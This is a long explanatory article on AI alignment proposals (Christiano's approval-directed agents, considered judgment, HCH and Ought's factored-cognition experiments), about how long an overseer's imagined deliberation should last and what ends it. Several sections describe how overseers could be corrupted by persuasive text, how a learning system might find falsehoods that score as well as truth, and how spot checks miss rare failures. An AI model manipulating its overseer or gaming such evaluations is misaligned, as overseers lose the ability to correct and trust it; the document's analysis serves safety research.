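# How long an AI overseer's hypothetical deliberation should last, and what ends it

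## What hypothetical deliberation is and how its length is measured

Hypothetical deliberation is thinking that a person never does, but whose result an AI system predicts or computes and then acts on. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. The overseer is the person whose judgment the AI should follow, and the overseer's considered judgment is the conclusion they would reach at the end of the imagined thinking. Anyone who proposes such a system has to decide how long the imagined thinking lasts and what ends it. Published proposals range from a few hours to many years, and some leave both questions open.

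Suppose a medical foundation uses an AI to run its grants, and the AI must choose whether to fund a large trial of a cheap existing drug in patients with heart failure or a slower programme to find a blood test for pancreatic cancer. The overseer, a staff physician, has ten minutes, enough to read two summaries and prefer the drug trial. With a month, she could check the statistics, call people who know the cancer team, and perhaps discover that an earlier trial of the same drug failed. With several years, she might also change her mind about a question of values, such as how to weigh a few extra years for the old against many for the middle-aged. Her ten-minute answer depends on her shortage of time as well as on what she wants, which is the reason for having the AI work out what she would say after longer thought and do that instead.

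### Acting on the rating an overseer would give

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this idea concrete in 2014 with a proposal he called approval-directed agents. *Approval directed agents*, one of his essays on AI control carried by the website Arbital, describes a human named Hugh who oversees an agent named Arthur. For each available action a, Arthur estimates the rating r(a) that Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[r(a)]. The expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say.

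The foundation's AI might estimate a 70 per cent chance that, after a month of deliberation, the physician would rate the drug trial 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 30 per cent chance that she would find the earlier failure and rate it 0.1. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the AI is almost sure she would rate the blood test 0.7, it funds the blood test, even though she would probably prefer the drug trial.

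The overseer therefore has to choose her ratings with the AI's uncertainty in mind. In Christiano's example, Arthur sees a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by rating needless caution only slightly below the best action. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting at a sound bridge and 0 for driving onto one that collapses, waiting has the higher expected rating. He can also refuse to rate a crossing highly unless Arthur knew it was safe. Longer deliberation would not remove this problem, because it would improve Hugh's knowledge but not Arthur's.

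Arthur takes an action only if it looks good both to Arthur and to Hugh, the overseer, so the weaker judge of the two limits the quality of the decision. Longer imagined deliberation improves Hugh's judgment, as do the other imagined resources on Christiano's list, including powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

Christiano has applied the same device to whole worlds. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he defines the utility of a possible world, U(w), as how good he would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection", and U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after the same process. An agent that maximises expected U needs a probability for each world and an account of what it means for an action to bring a world about, while one that maximises expected U′ can leave those questions to the imagined reflection. Neither definition specifies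 how long the reflection lasts.

An overseer needs much less reflection to evaluate an AI's actions than to evaluate whole worlds. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that to evaluate a whole future, which may span billions of years, a person would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become radically different and wiser. To evaluate an AI's action well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Enough reflection would reveal which box it is, but this doesn't help an AI that cannot work it out for itself. The overseer only has to think for at least as long as the AI has, with at least as much evidence, and say which box is more likely to hold the diamond.

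This is a good argument against requiring centuries of reflection before anyone funds a drug trial, but it does not show that ten minutes is enough. An AI that has absorbed the whole literature on heart failure knows things a physician would need years to learn, and by Christiano's own standard the physician has to learn them too.

Christiano also uses "considered judgment" in a more exact sense. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person spends a few days on a question Q. He may write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and he also has an oracle that instantly returns his considered judgment on any other question. The definition is deliberately circular. Let J be the oracle, a function from questions to answers, and let Rᴶ(Q) be the answer the person gives to Q with J's help. J reflects his considered judgment when J = Rᴶ, meaning that another few days of work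 on any question would leave its answer unchanged. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one such J exists if its answers may be partly random.

The theorem does not guarantee that J is any good, because an answer can survive further reflection without being right. Christiano imagines an answer so corrupting that anyone who reads it gives that same answer to any question. An oracle that returned this answer to every question would also satisfy the equation. He thinks such an extreme case is unlikely, and hopes that enough scrutiny at each step would catch milder ones.

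### What imagined time costs

The AI predicts the overseer's thinking instead of waiting for it, so a year of hypothetical deliberation need not take any real time. As Christiano puts it, the overseer, Hugh, can spend his actual time relaxing on the beach. Similarly, an accountant who has known a client for twenty years can often tell at once what the client would decide after a week with the figures.

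Christiano's scheme for computing considered judgment keeps a real person involved but takes little of their time. Each question has a 1 per cent chance of going to the person for help, and otherwise the machine predicts what the person would have said. If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, the person does an average of about fourteen minutes of work per question, only slightly more than the physician had to begin with.

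However, the longer the deliberation, the greater the risk of predicting it wrongly. The 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* defends the general idea of approval-directed agents but rejects the methods Christiano later proposed for building them. It estimates that a useful AI would probably need to evaluate possible plans billions or trillions of times, far more than people could, so a learned imitation of the overseer must do the evaluations. The post leaves open what happens when the imitation differs from the real person.

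The foundation can check the AI's predictions about short deliberations by giving the physician a real week with some of the plans and comparing her conclusions with what the AI predicted. It cannot do this for ten years of thought about every grant. In his essay on abstract approval-direction at Arbital, Christiano accepts the same limit for systems that learn from examples of the overseer's judgment. Someone has to carry out the reflection behind each example, so it has to be short, and he mentions interactions of about a week. He leaves open whether so little reflection, even with AI assistance, makes a person well enough informed. For longer deliberations, the AI has to extrapolate from how the overseer thinks over days to how she would think over years.

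### Three measures of length

"How long" has one meaning when a single person thinks once and then answers, but several when the AI imagines many copies of the overseer, or one copy working in steps. The window is the time one copy has for one step before it must answer and stop. The unbroken stretch is the longest time any single imagined mind keeps thinking with its memories intact. Total labour is the sum of imagined thinking time over every copy and step.

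The AI could imagine 1,000 hours of thought about the two research plans, roughly half a working year, in different ways. It could imagine one physician who works for the full 1,000 hours and then answers, in which case the window, the unbroken stretch and the total labour are all 1,000 hours. It could instead imagine 1,000 copies of her, each of whom spends one hour on one part of the file and passes on a note. The total labour is then still 1,000 hours, but the window and the unbroken stretch are one hour each. Or it could imagine a single physician who must write down an answer every hour but remembers all the earlier hours, so that her window is one hour and her unbroken stretch is 1,000 hours.

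The gap widens quickly once copies can pass questions to further copies. If each copy consults ten more, down to three levels below the top, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies and, at an hour each, 1,111 hours of labour. With six levels, the total is 1,111,111 hours, or about 127 years of nonstop thinking, though no copy has thought for longer than an hour.

Total labour limits how much material the deliberation can cover. The window limits how hard a single step can be, since an argument that takes a week to understand will not fit into an hour unless someone can divide it into parts. The unbroken stretch limits how much any one mind can change from the person who started, so it bears most directly on value drift, a change in what the reflecting person cares about that the person at the start would not accept as a correction. In the Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano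 prefers short periods partly because of value drift. He expects "what I would say after a few hours" to stay close to ordinary life, and he is much less sure of what he would say after a very long time.

Christiano's essays give no single figure for how long the deliberation lasts. The rule for Arthur has Hugh consider an action "at length". When Christiano rewrites that rule as a question for a system that understands ordinary language, Hugh gets a few hours. The person with the oracle gets a few days. These figures are compatible, because the few days cover only the time the person spends with the oracle, whose answers can stand for a vast amount of further labour. Comparing only the stated times would make it seem that the design with the oracle involves slightly more thought than the one without, when it may involve millions of times more.

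### Length and stopping rule

How long a hypothetical deliberation lasts and who or what ends it are separate design choices. A written exam and a jury's deliberation may both take three hours, but the exam ends when time runs out and the jury finishes when its members agree. Similarly, a hypothetical deliberation can have a fixed budget, which is a limit on time or steps set before it begins, or it can be self-ended, which means the person inside it declares it finished. The stopping rule is the condition that ends the deliberation and makes its current result the answer.

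Let c(t) be the answer the physician would give if someone stopped her after time t. With a fixed budget T, the AI acts on c(T). With self-ended deliberation, it acts on c(τ), where τ is when she would declare herself finished. The AI then also has to predict when she would stop, and if she never would, it has no answer to act on.

Suppose she prefers the drug trial after ten minutes. After a month she prefers the blood test, because she has found that the earlier trial failed. After three years she prefers the drug trial again, because she has learned that the earlier trial used too small a dose. The length of the budget then decides which plan gets the money. If she could instead stop when satisfied, and felt satisfied after a month, she would choose the blood test without learning about the dose. If she had preferred the drug trial at every moment, any budget or stopping point would have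 given the same result, so the dispute about length and stopping concerns only questions on which the answer keeps changing.

The table classifies four designs by both choices. In HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who have the same help. Christiano presents it in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* as his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a problematic one, and does not say how long each step lasts. The hour and the ten years in the table are illustrations.

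| Design | Window | Unbroken stretch | Total labour | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute rating | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | The clock |
| HCH with an hour per copy | 1 hour | 1 hour | No limit in the ideal version | The clock, for each copy; the top copy's answer is the result |
| A simulated person thinking for ten years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | The clock |
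| A person who thinks until satisfied | None | Not known in advance | Not known in advance | The person's own declaration |

The simulated person resembles a simplified form of the proposal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). A commenter in the online discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* likened that proposal to defining an AI's goals through "brain emulations with powerful computers". In the table, the simulated person and the ten-minute rating both have a fixed time limit, but the simulated person's is about half a million times as long. The person who thinks until satisfied might need less time than either, if less than ten minutes were enough. Designers can also combine the two rules, for instance by having the physician stop when she is satisfied or at the end of the tenth year, whichever comes first. The AI would then always have an answer to act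 on, although she would not yet regard that answer as finished if the time limit had stopped her.

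## Short windows joined together

HCH gets a large amount of imagined thinking out of short windows because each copy of the overseer can hand parts of a question to other copies. Christiano published the idea in January 2016. In the version on Arbital, he starts with a person who has a machine that answers every question exactly as she would. He then gives the imitated person the same kind of machine, so she can question an imagined copy of herself, who can question a further copy, and so on without limit.

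The overseer has to make the questions end. If the physician at the medical foundation passed on "Should we fund the drug trial?" word for word, her copy would do the same, and no copy would ever work on the question. She has to answer the questions she can and split the rest into smaller ones. She might ask whether earlier research supports the drug. The copy who receives that question might ask which trials exist and what each one found, and a copy further down might only have to look up the dose in one of them, without asking anyone else. The copies then pass their answers back up to the top copy, and the AI acts on the top copy's conclusion. If the questions do not keep getting smaller, many different sets of answers may satisfy the definition, including the self-repeating corrupt answer that Christiano worried about in his essay on considered judgment.

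A real AI could only approximate this. In one version, which Christiano writes HCHᴾ, an algorithm P predicts what the person would say after consulting P's own predictions. In another, max-HCHᴬ, a learning algorithm A looks for the answer that the person would score highest after consulting A. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm that runs it. Christiano is unsure whether either would keep reflecting the person's judgment. He thinks a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve her interests.

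The definition of HCH sets no time per step, so a person given one minute per question and a person given a week would each produce an HCH.

### Follow-up questions and time limits

A copy in HCH answers once and then disappears. If the physician finds the answer unclear, she can only put a new question to a fresh copy, who has no memory of the first exchange. A variant called strong HCH lets copies exchange further messages. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research non-profit Ought, explains how the messages work. A copy who writes to another receives a reply and a pointer, a label for the other copy's state of mind after the exchange. She can send her next message to that state, go back to an earlier state and ask something different, or give a third copy two pointers and have the copies they refer to debate each other. She can repeat these steps as often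 as she likes.

Follow-up messages can lengthen the unbroken stretch of thinking. A copy who spends 15 minutes on each of 40 messages, and remembers them all, has been thinking for ten hours. Ought's implementation does not have this problem. Nobody can save a real worker's state of mind and restart it later, so a different worker handles each message and reads the written record of the exchange so far. Anything the previous worker thought but did not write down is lost.

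In Ought's designs, each worker has 15 minutes for a short task, and the system may call on workers at most n times. In the simplest design with more than one call, workers take turns on the same problem, and each leaves notes for the next. In another, a worker can ask other workers sub-questions, and they can do the same, until the n calls run out. With no limit on n, this design becomes HCH. Ought wants a finite n because it hopes eventually to guarantee that some finite amount of work is enough to reach any achievable quality of answer.

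Each worker has a limited budget. When she asks a sub-question, she decides how much of what remains can be used to answer it. Any unused part comes back to her with the answer, and she can use it on another part of the problem.

The 15-minute limit is harder to enforce. If the worker's clock keeps running while she waits for answers, the whole tree has to finish within her 15 minutes, and there is little point in asking for help. If the clock stops, she can keep thinking while she waits, perhaps for days. Ought prefers to stop the clock and bring in a new worker whenever an answer arrives, using written notes to pass on the earlier worker's progress. In an imagined deliberation, the AI can avoid the problem by having every answer arrive instantly.

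In a talk on the same research, Ought (2018) again gives 15 minutes as an example of a short limit, and expects a single action, such as asking one sub-question, to take a few minutes at most. Ought's designs have a stated time limit, though its account of strong HCH doesn't limit how long two copies may converse.

### A tree of 15-minute windows

Suppose the foundation's AI imagines a tree of copies with 15 minutes each. The physician at the top asks ten sub-questions, each copy who receives one asks ten more, and this continues until there are five levels below the top. The copies at the lowest level answer without asking anyone. The number of windows is

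1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111.

At 15 minutes each, the windows add up to about 27,800 hours of labour, which is more than three years of nonstop thought or about 14 years of full-time work. Each window is still only 15 minutes long, and so is each unbroken stretch of thought.

If every copy sends out her ten sub-questions together, the whole deliberation takes 90 minutes. The longest chain runs through six copies, one at each level, and each spends a total of 15 minutes writing her questions and reading the answers. If every copy instead waits for one answer before she asks the next question, only one copy works at a time, and the deliberation takes the full 27,800 hours. Waiting lets her use what she has just learned. Once she knows that an earlier trial of the drug failed, she can ask why, a question she might not have thought of at the start.

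With Ought's budget, the physician would start with 111,111 windows. After using one herself, she could give 11,111 to each of her ten sub-questions. If the copy who looks into the cost of the blood test needs only 2,000, the physician gets 9,111 back and can use them to look further into the failed trial.

None of this shows that 111,111 people with 15 minutes each could work out as much as one person could in 14 years. That depends on how well the problem can be divided among many people.

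### Reasons to keep windows short

The physician's colleagues have often seen her spend 15 minutes on a file and know roughly what she does in that time, but nobody has seen what she would be like after 14 years of thinking only about research grants. A short window keeps each imagined copy close to the person the foundation chose to trust, because the copy has little time to change and the next one starts from the same person.

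Short windows also make it easier to check the AI's predictions against the real physician. She could work through 400 randomly chosen windows, with the same questions and notes as her copies, in 100 hours, which is tedious but possible.

Such checks would miss rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one window in 10,000 goes wrong, the foundation would need about 30,000 checks with no failures. That is 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of the physician's working time. The checks also test only whether the AI predicts her correctly. If a clever argument in the notes would mislead the real physician, and the AI predicts her mistaken answer, the two answers match and the window passes.

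Ought keeps the time limit short mainly to stop workers from relying on knowledge that exists only in their heads. Someone who works on a problem for a month builds up hunches and habits that she could not fully write down and nobody else can inspect. Ought argues that if each worker has only 15 minutes and sees only what others have passed to her, anything that influences a later worker has to be in the written record, so no hidden state can build up between steps. A bad result would then have to come from a series of steps, each of which someone had endorsed. Ought calls this a better starting point than a system trained only on results, though far from a guarantee.

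Ought also sees a security advantage in short messages, since a sentence or two has less room for manipulative content than a long document. But it expects the best messages to be somewhat longer than those in its own examples, most of which are very brief. A copy who may read only one line about the failed trial is harder to manipulate, but she is also less likely to notice that the dose was too small.

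### An argument by induction

One supporter of Christiano's approach has sketched how these advantages might support an argument that the whole system is safe. The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If we can show that the deliberation starts with safe questions and that each step turns safe questions into safe questions, we can conclude that it never reaches an unsafe one.

Let N be the set of questions that could reach the AI from the outside world. Let Q contain every question in N and every sub-question a copy could produce by spending an hour on a question already in Q. A question is corrupting if a copy that spent an hour on it would likely undergo significant value drift.

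The first premise is that hardly anything in N is corrupting. Most people can spend an hour with almost any ordinary page of text without their values changing. The second premise is that a copy whose values are intact will not deliberately turn a harmless question into a corrupting one, because this would take considerable effort and she would have no reason to want it unless something had already corrupted her. She might still do it by accident, so the system also needs a defence against random errors. It could run the same step several times with small random differences and take a vote. If all this holds, no question in Q is corrupting, however many copies take part.

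The argument looks strongest for problems such as a Go position or a mathematical conjecture. Neither a Go position nor any smaller problem derived from it is likely to change what a person cares about. The supporter offered the sketch as an illustration of what a positive argument for safety could look like, but acknowledged that it was informal and wanted a much better argument before anyone ran such a system for real.

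The sketch deals mainly with questions, which travel down the tree. A copy also reads the answers that come back up, and she may read ten of them for every question she receives. Those answers have to be harmless too, and even a well-meaning copy can send up a bad argument that she sincerely believes.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, raised three objections to this argument. *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for criticisms of Christiano's approach, later awarded $5,000 for one of Dai's posts and the discussion around it. The award was for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

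Dai also questioned the supporter's assumption that no other powerful reasoner would exist to write a page of text designed to corrupt the overseer. He replied that an attacker might need only a model of how the overseer responds to text and a fairly crude search for the text that moves her most. The system would then be safe only if its builders were far ahead of everyone else, and nobody knows how far ahead they would have to be. Corrupting text could also come from inside the system. In max-HCHᴬ, a learning algorithm searches for answers that a person will score highly, and a persuasive falsehood can score as well as the truth.

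He also pointed out that the system changes the world once people read its answers, so later questions no longer come from the world that the argument started with. Someone could ask the system a series of innocent-looking questions, use the answers to learn what persuades the overseer, and then write a page that corrupts her. The builders would have to stop all information from passing from one deliberation to the next, or show that the system and the society around it are safe together. The supporter found this the most interesting of the three and had no good answer to it.

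His remaining objection applies even without an attacker or repeated use. Short-lived copies have to pass information to one another to do the work of one person who thinks for days or years. One copy may mistake an error that changes her values for a philosophical insight and pass it on, so the error persists after her window of an hour or 15 minutes ends.

Suppose the physician's copies have to decide how to weigh a few extra years for the old against many years for the middle-aged. One copy concludes that patients who will die within ten years whatever happens should count for nothing, and writes a short, forceful argument. The copy above her is convinced by it and builds it into her own answer. In the tree of 15-minute windows, the idea can reach the top within 90 minutes. In Ought's design, where workers take turns and leave notes, it could pass through 1,000 workers, each of whom extends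 it a little. The idea would then have been developed continuously for 250 hours, although no worker thought for longer than 15 minutes. The 15-minute window therefore doesn't limit how far the notes can drift, even though it limits the drift in any one mind.

Each new copy at least starts with the physician's original values. Someone who has spent months talking herself into a strange view may no longer see what is strange about it, while a copy who meets it for the first time may object at once. Short windows have this advantage over one long stretch, but it is small if she tends to find the idea convincing. Dai argued that averaging over random differences removes only chance errors, and that the overseer may lean towards certain bad arguments by nature, or because an hour alone with a strange question is an unusual situation.

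These objections rest on a more general doubt. Dai thought that we would need a deep understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad to show that a system handles philosophical arguments correctly, and that we do not have one. He did not rule out some surprising way around this. He compared the problem with public-key cryptography, where researchers took decades to find an adequate definition of security and attackers broke all of the earliest schemes in use. Cryptographers could at least test their schemes and prove theorems about them, which he expected to be much harder in AI alignment.

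### Eleven corrupted windows

A very low rate of corruption can still be too high for a large tree. If each window has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a corrupted answer, a tree of 111,111 windows will produce about 11 corrupted answers on average, and the chance that it produces none is about one in 67,000. Ought similarly argues that the more often a system calls on its workers, the more likely it is that one of them fails, so reliability has to improve along with capability.

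About ten of the eleven would be at the lowest level, because 90 per cent of the copies are there. Whether they do any harm depends on what the copies above them do with their answers. Let q be the chance that a window becomes corrupted by itself, b the number of sub-questions per copy, and p the chance that a copy who receives a corrupted answer adopts the error and passes it on. An error that starts k levels below the top has to survive k readers. The expected number of errors that start at that level and reach the final answer is therefore

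q × bᵏ × pᵏ = q(bp)ᵏ.

The table applies this to the example, with q = 1/10,000 and b = 10. The last two columns compare copies who pass on half of the corrupted answers they receive with copies who pass on one in ten.

| Levels below the top | Windows | Expected corrupted windows | Errors reaching the top if p = 1/2 | Errors reaching the top if p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
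| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.3125 | 0.0001 |
| All levels | 111,111 | 11.1 | 0.39 | 0.0006 |

With ten sub-questions per copy and p = 1/2, each extra level adds five times as much risk as the one before, even though the reader catches half of all corrupted answers. The added risk shrinks from level to level only when bp is below 1, so a reader with ten sub-questions has to reject more than nine in ten corrupted answers, while a reader with two has to reject just over half. A narrower tree is therefore easier to keep safe at a given depth, but it does much less work.

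The calculation counts only errors that travel upwards. A corrupted copy near the top can also do harm downwards, because she chooses the questions for everyone below her. In the example, each of the ten copies just under the physician directs 11,110 others. The chance that at least one of the ten becomes corrupted is only about one in 1,000, but a corrupted copy could turn a tenth of the deliberation towards defending her mistake.

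Voting can reduce q. If three copies answer each question and the majority answer is used, a random error gets through only when at least two copies make it. The chance of that is about 3q², or three in 100 million. Total labour rises to about 83,300 hours, and the expected number of corrupted answers falls from 11 to about 0.003.

However, this works only if the copies fail independently, and copies of the same person may well fail on the same questions. Suppose instead that most questions are harmless, but one in 10,000 leads to an argument that convinces nine copies out of ten. The tree again contains about 11 such questions. Without voting, about 10 of them produce a corrupted answer. With three copies per question, the chance that at least two accept the argument is 97 per cent, so the expected number of corrupted answers rises to almost 11. Voting slightly increases the errors here,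 although it removed almost all of them in the earlier case, where the average failure rate per window was nearly the same.

A similar condition applies when a system combines several AI models instead of several copies of a person. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes safety guarantees that hold as long as an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. The guarantees depend on how much the good models overlap, and it remains an open question where the good models come from. Asking several different people would make a shared weakness less likely, but the result would no longer be one overseer's considered judgment.

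Ought has suggested other ways to catch errors. Workers could leave every question open, so that a later worker can correct an answer and the correction spreads to everything that relied on it. A worker could also ask for a record of the whole tree and have others check it for signs of trouble. This is meant to catch failures that nobody can see from a single window, where each worker does something reasonable but the combined result is wrong. Ought is unsure how well it would work, because the people who inspect the record also see only a small part at a time.

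In a further technique, which Ought calls meta-execution, a worker receives a pointer to a passage instead of the passage itself, and asks other workers about its parts. No single worker then has to read the whole of an argument that might corrupt her. This helps only if the workers can judge the argument from its pieces.

How well a tree filters out corruption therefore depends on the kind of question. In one of Ought's examples, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 asks someone else for 300 × 5,019 and receives 1,505,700. She can check that in a few seconds, whatever state of mind the other worker was in. The physician's copies can also look up the dose again in the published trial, but they have no published source for how much a year of an old patient's life should count. If one copy passes a bad argument about that up the tree, only another copy of the same physician can check it,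 and that copy has 15 minutes to read the argument and may find it just as convincing.

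## Whether short windows can replace one long stretch of thought

Even if no copy passed on a corrupted argument, a tree of short windows might give a worse answer than one person who kept thinking. Defenders of HCH often describe it as a substitute for a human who thinks for a very long time. If they are right, an AI could benefit from years of thought without imagining a mind that runs for years.

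Let c(T) again be the overseer's answer after thinking alone for a time T, and let h(w, n) be the answer from a tree of n copies, each with a window of length w. The claim is that for any question and any T, h(w, n) equals c(T) for some n, even if w stays at 15 minutes. The tree may use far more labour than the single thinker. The claim matters only when w is much shorter than T, since a copy with a window as long as T could do all the work herself.

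One supporter thinks the case for safety needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could do as well as an expert. For example, enough copies of a business owner might draft a contract as well as someone who had drafted many. When a question has a right answer, such as which dose an earlier drug trial used, the weaker claim is enough because it doesn't matter how the tree gets there. But if the medical foundation wants to know how its physician would weigh the old against the middle-aged, the tree has to reach the conclusion she would have reached, even if an expert would have reached a different one.

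### Choosing a house with many copies

The usual argument for the claim uses the example of someone deciding where to buy a house. She could choose among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of relevant features, such as safety and price. Given enough time, she could examine them all in turn, but she could instead have enough copies of herself that each checks a single feature of a single neighbourhood. Other copies would combine the reports on each neighbourhood into an overall judgment, and still others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knock-out tournament, until one was left.

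Checking 20 features in each of 30 neighbourhoods in 200 cities takes 120,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, that is 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. The tournament between the 6,000 neighbourhoods adds 5,999 comparisons, which fit into 13 rounds, and no copy needs to think for longer than 15 minutes on any check or comparison.

The example works well because the buyer knows at the start which features matter to her. Many real buyers find this out by looking at houses. Someone who began by asking about schools may realise at the tenth viewing that noise matters more to her, but no copy in the tree attends ten viewings.

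### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything like what one person does when given a long time. He accepted that many problems divide well, as production lines show. But a general method has to divide every problem it is given, and then every sub-problem, and a single problem that people cannot divide may be enough to make it fail.

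Wentworth's main objection is that good ways to divide a problem are scarce. Whoever splits a task has to decide what each worker needs to know and what each should report back. Wentworth, who has worked in growing organisations, thinks people rarely find a good new way to do this. He argues that anyone who could do it reliably could make a great deal of money.

He also argues that some judgments cannot be delegated. If the physician knows too little statistics to tell a real expert from a convincing fraud, she probably also knows too little to judge advice about which expert to trust. The question she writes at the top of the tree presents the same difficulty. It only approximates what she wants to know, and if the wording misses the point, no copy below her can discover this without checking with her. Wentworth says this happens all the time in software companies, where a boss can explain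 a problem in reasonable detail and the staff still solve the wrong one.

Wei Dai was himself sceptical of HCH, but he questioned whether real organisations are good evidence about it. Economists attribute most of their inefficiency to people's differing interests, whereas copies of one person want the same things and work for free. Wentworth replied that he had seen many coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. Another participant described a shared house whose members trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating pandemic rules. They solved the problem by putting a price on each unit of infection risk, so that everyone could see what a visit would cost the others. These cases suggest that shared goals are not enough to prevent coordination problems, though copies of one person would be more likely than colleagues or housemates to understand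 each other's notes.

Other defenders replied that HCH could devote more than 99 per cent of its labour to checking. The top copy could pass her question unaltered to many teams, who would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. This would be very inefficient, but HCH doesn't need to be efficient, and a careful person might get an "I don't know" from it instead of a wrong answer. Wentworth answered that she would have to know which checks to set up. Watching the tree at work would not show her which questions no one had asked, unless she already knew them.

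Wentworth acknowledged that a person who thinks alone for years has the same blind spots. He still considered an imagined long reflection special, because it does as well as the person would have done anyway. Every departure from it needs a separate argument that the change has not made errors more likely.

### Work that may not divide

Another critic compared a copy who has one hour, with a tree of other copies below her, to a single person who thinks for a hundred years. Both break problems into smaller ones, but the single person can go back and forth between asking questions and working on the answers millions of times, while the copy can do so only as often as her hour allows.

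A simple model shows why this might matter. People who understand a problem better usually ask better questions about it, so suppose each answer increases a copy's understanding by a fixed fraction f of its current level. After k answers, her understanding is (1 + f)ᵏ times its starting level. If she has time for ten questions and f is 0.5, her understanding grows to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times its starting level.

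Suppose the single thinker gains a thousandth as much from each question as the copy does, because she has to work out the answer herself in five minutes. She needs about 8,100 questions to catch up, which takes 676 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work. After eight months, she is at about 3,300 times her starting level, while the copy is still at 58. Adding more levels to the tree does not help, since the model already assumes perfect answers. The copy is limited by how many answers she can ask for and absorb.

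The numbers are invented, and real progress comes in jumps. The copy could also ask other copies which question to ask next. If choosing a question were much easier than solving the problem, the tree could exceed the limit. The critic doubted that it would be, because good questions often come from earlier failed attempts.

This limit seems serious for learning a subject. A radiologist learns to read scans by looking at thousands of them, and much of the skill she gains can't be written in a note. Copies could together put the rest into an excellent textbook, but no single copy would have time to read it.

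Noticing that a question is the wrong one may be equally hard. Suppose a copy looking up the dose in the earlier drug trial sees that the trial measured blood pressure but not survival. This might undermine the whole comparison with the cancer project, but she knows only that someone asked about a dose. She can mention it if she suspects that it matters, whereas someone who had spent a month on both plans would see at once that it did.

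The physician might also need a long time to work out what she values. She could test her opinion about old and middle-aged patients against dozens of cases, leave it for some months, and then find she no longer believed it. A tree can give each case to a different copy, but someone then has to decide how much each case should count when combining the verdicts. Starting each copy fresh protects her from drifting, but it also prevents her from gradually abandoning a bad view.

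### Programming in ten-minute turns

Experiments with people can test parts of the claim, although both sides have doubted that small ones could settle it. The critic with the hundred-year thinker gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would fail to show a tree of workers solving something like the hardest exercise in a textbook, if they did not know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. A defender of the approach replied that he would not expect a small number of people to manage this without further tricks, so a failure would not rule out a much larger tree working.

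*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from September to November 2018 in which programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each player inherited the previous players' code and a shared document of their notes. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, which is within the range for a single player, but the work was unevenly spread, with 15 of the puzzles having chains of five people or fewer. On one puzzle, the players came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one faulty line of code that nobody found in ten minutes.

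One player later described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the full puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Each player has to read the notes before doing new work. If reading takes eight minutes, a ten-minute window leaves two minutes for new work, so an hour of new work takes 30 players and 300 minutes of labour. A one-hour window leaves 52 minutes. If reading takes ten minutes, the ten-minute relay stops making progress, however many people join it. Good notes take less time to read, so some players spent their turns tidying the document.

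Goldhaber and Evans caution that they made no rigorous comparison with people working alone and that practised players might do better. The relay was also a single chain, whereas HCH can work on many parts at once. Still, the relay shows that a short window can hamper work more than its length suggests when each person needs to know what the others have done.

The experiment provides less evidence about values. Project Euler automatically confirms correct answers, so the players in a chain with a bug at least know they have not finished, but a judgment about values has no such check.

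### Film reviews judged one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only a small part of it. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

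The analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. In the table, depth 0 means judges saw only the claim, depth 1 adds quotations, and depth 2 puts smaller claims between the quotations and the main claim. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more reviews.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
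| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

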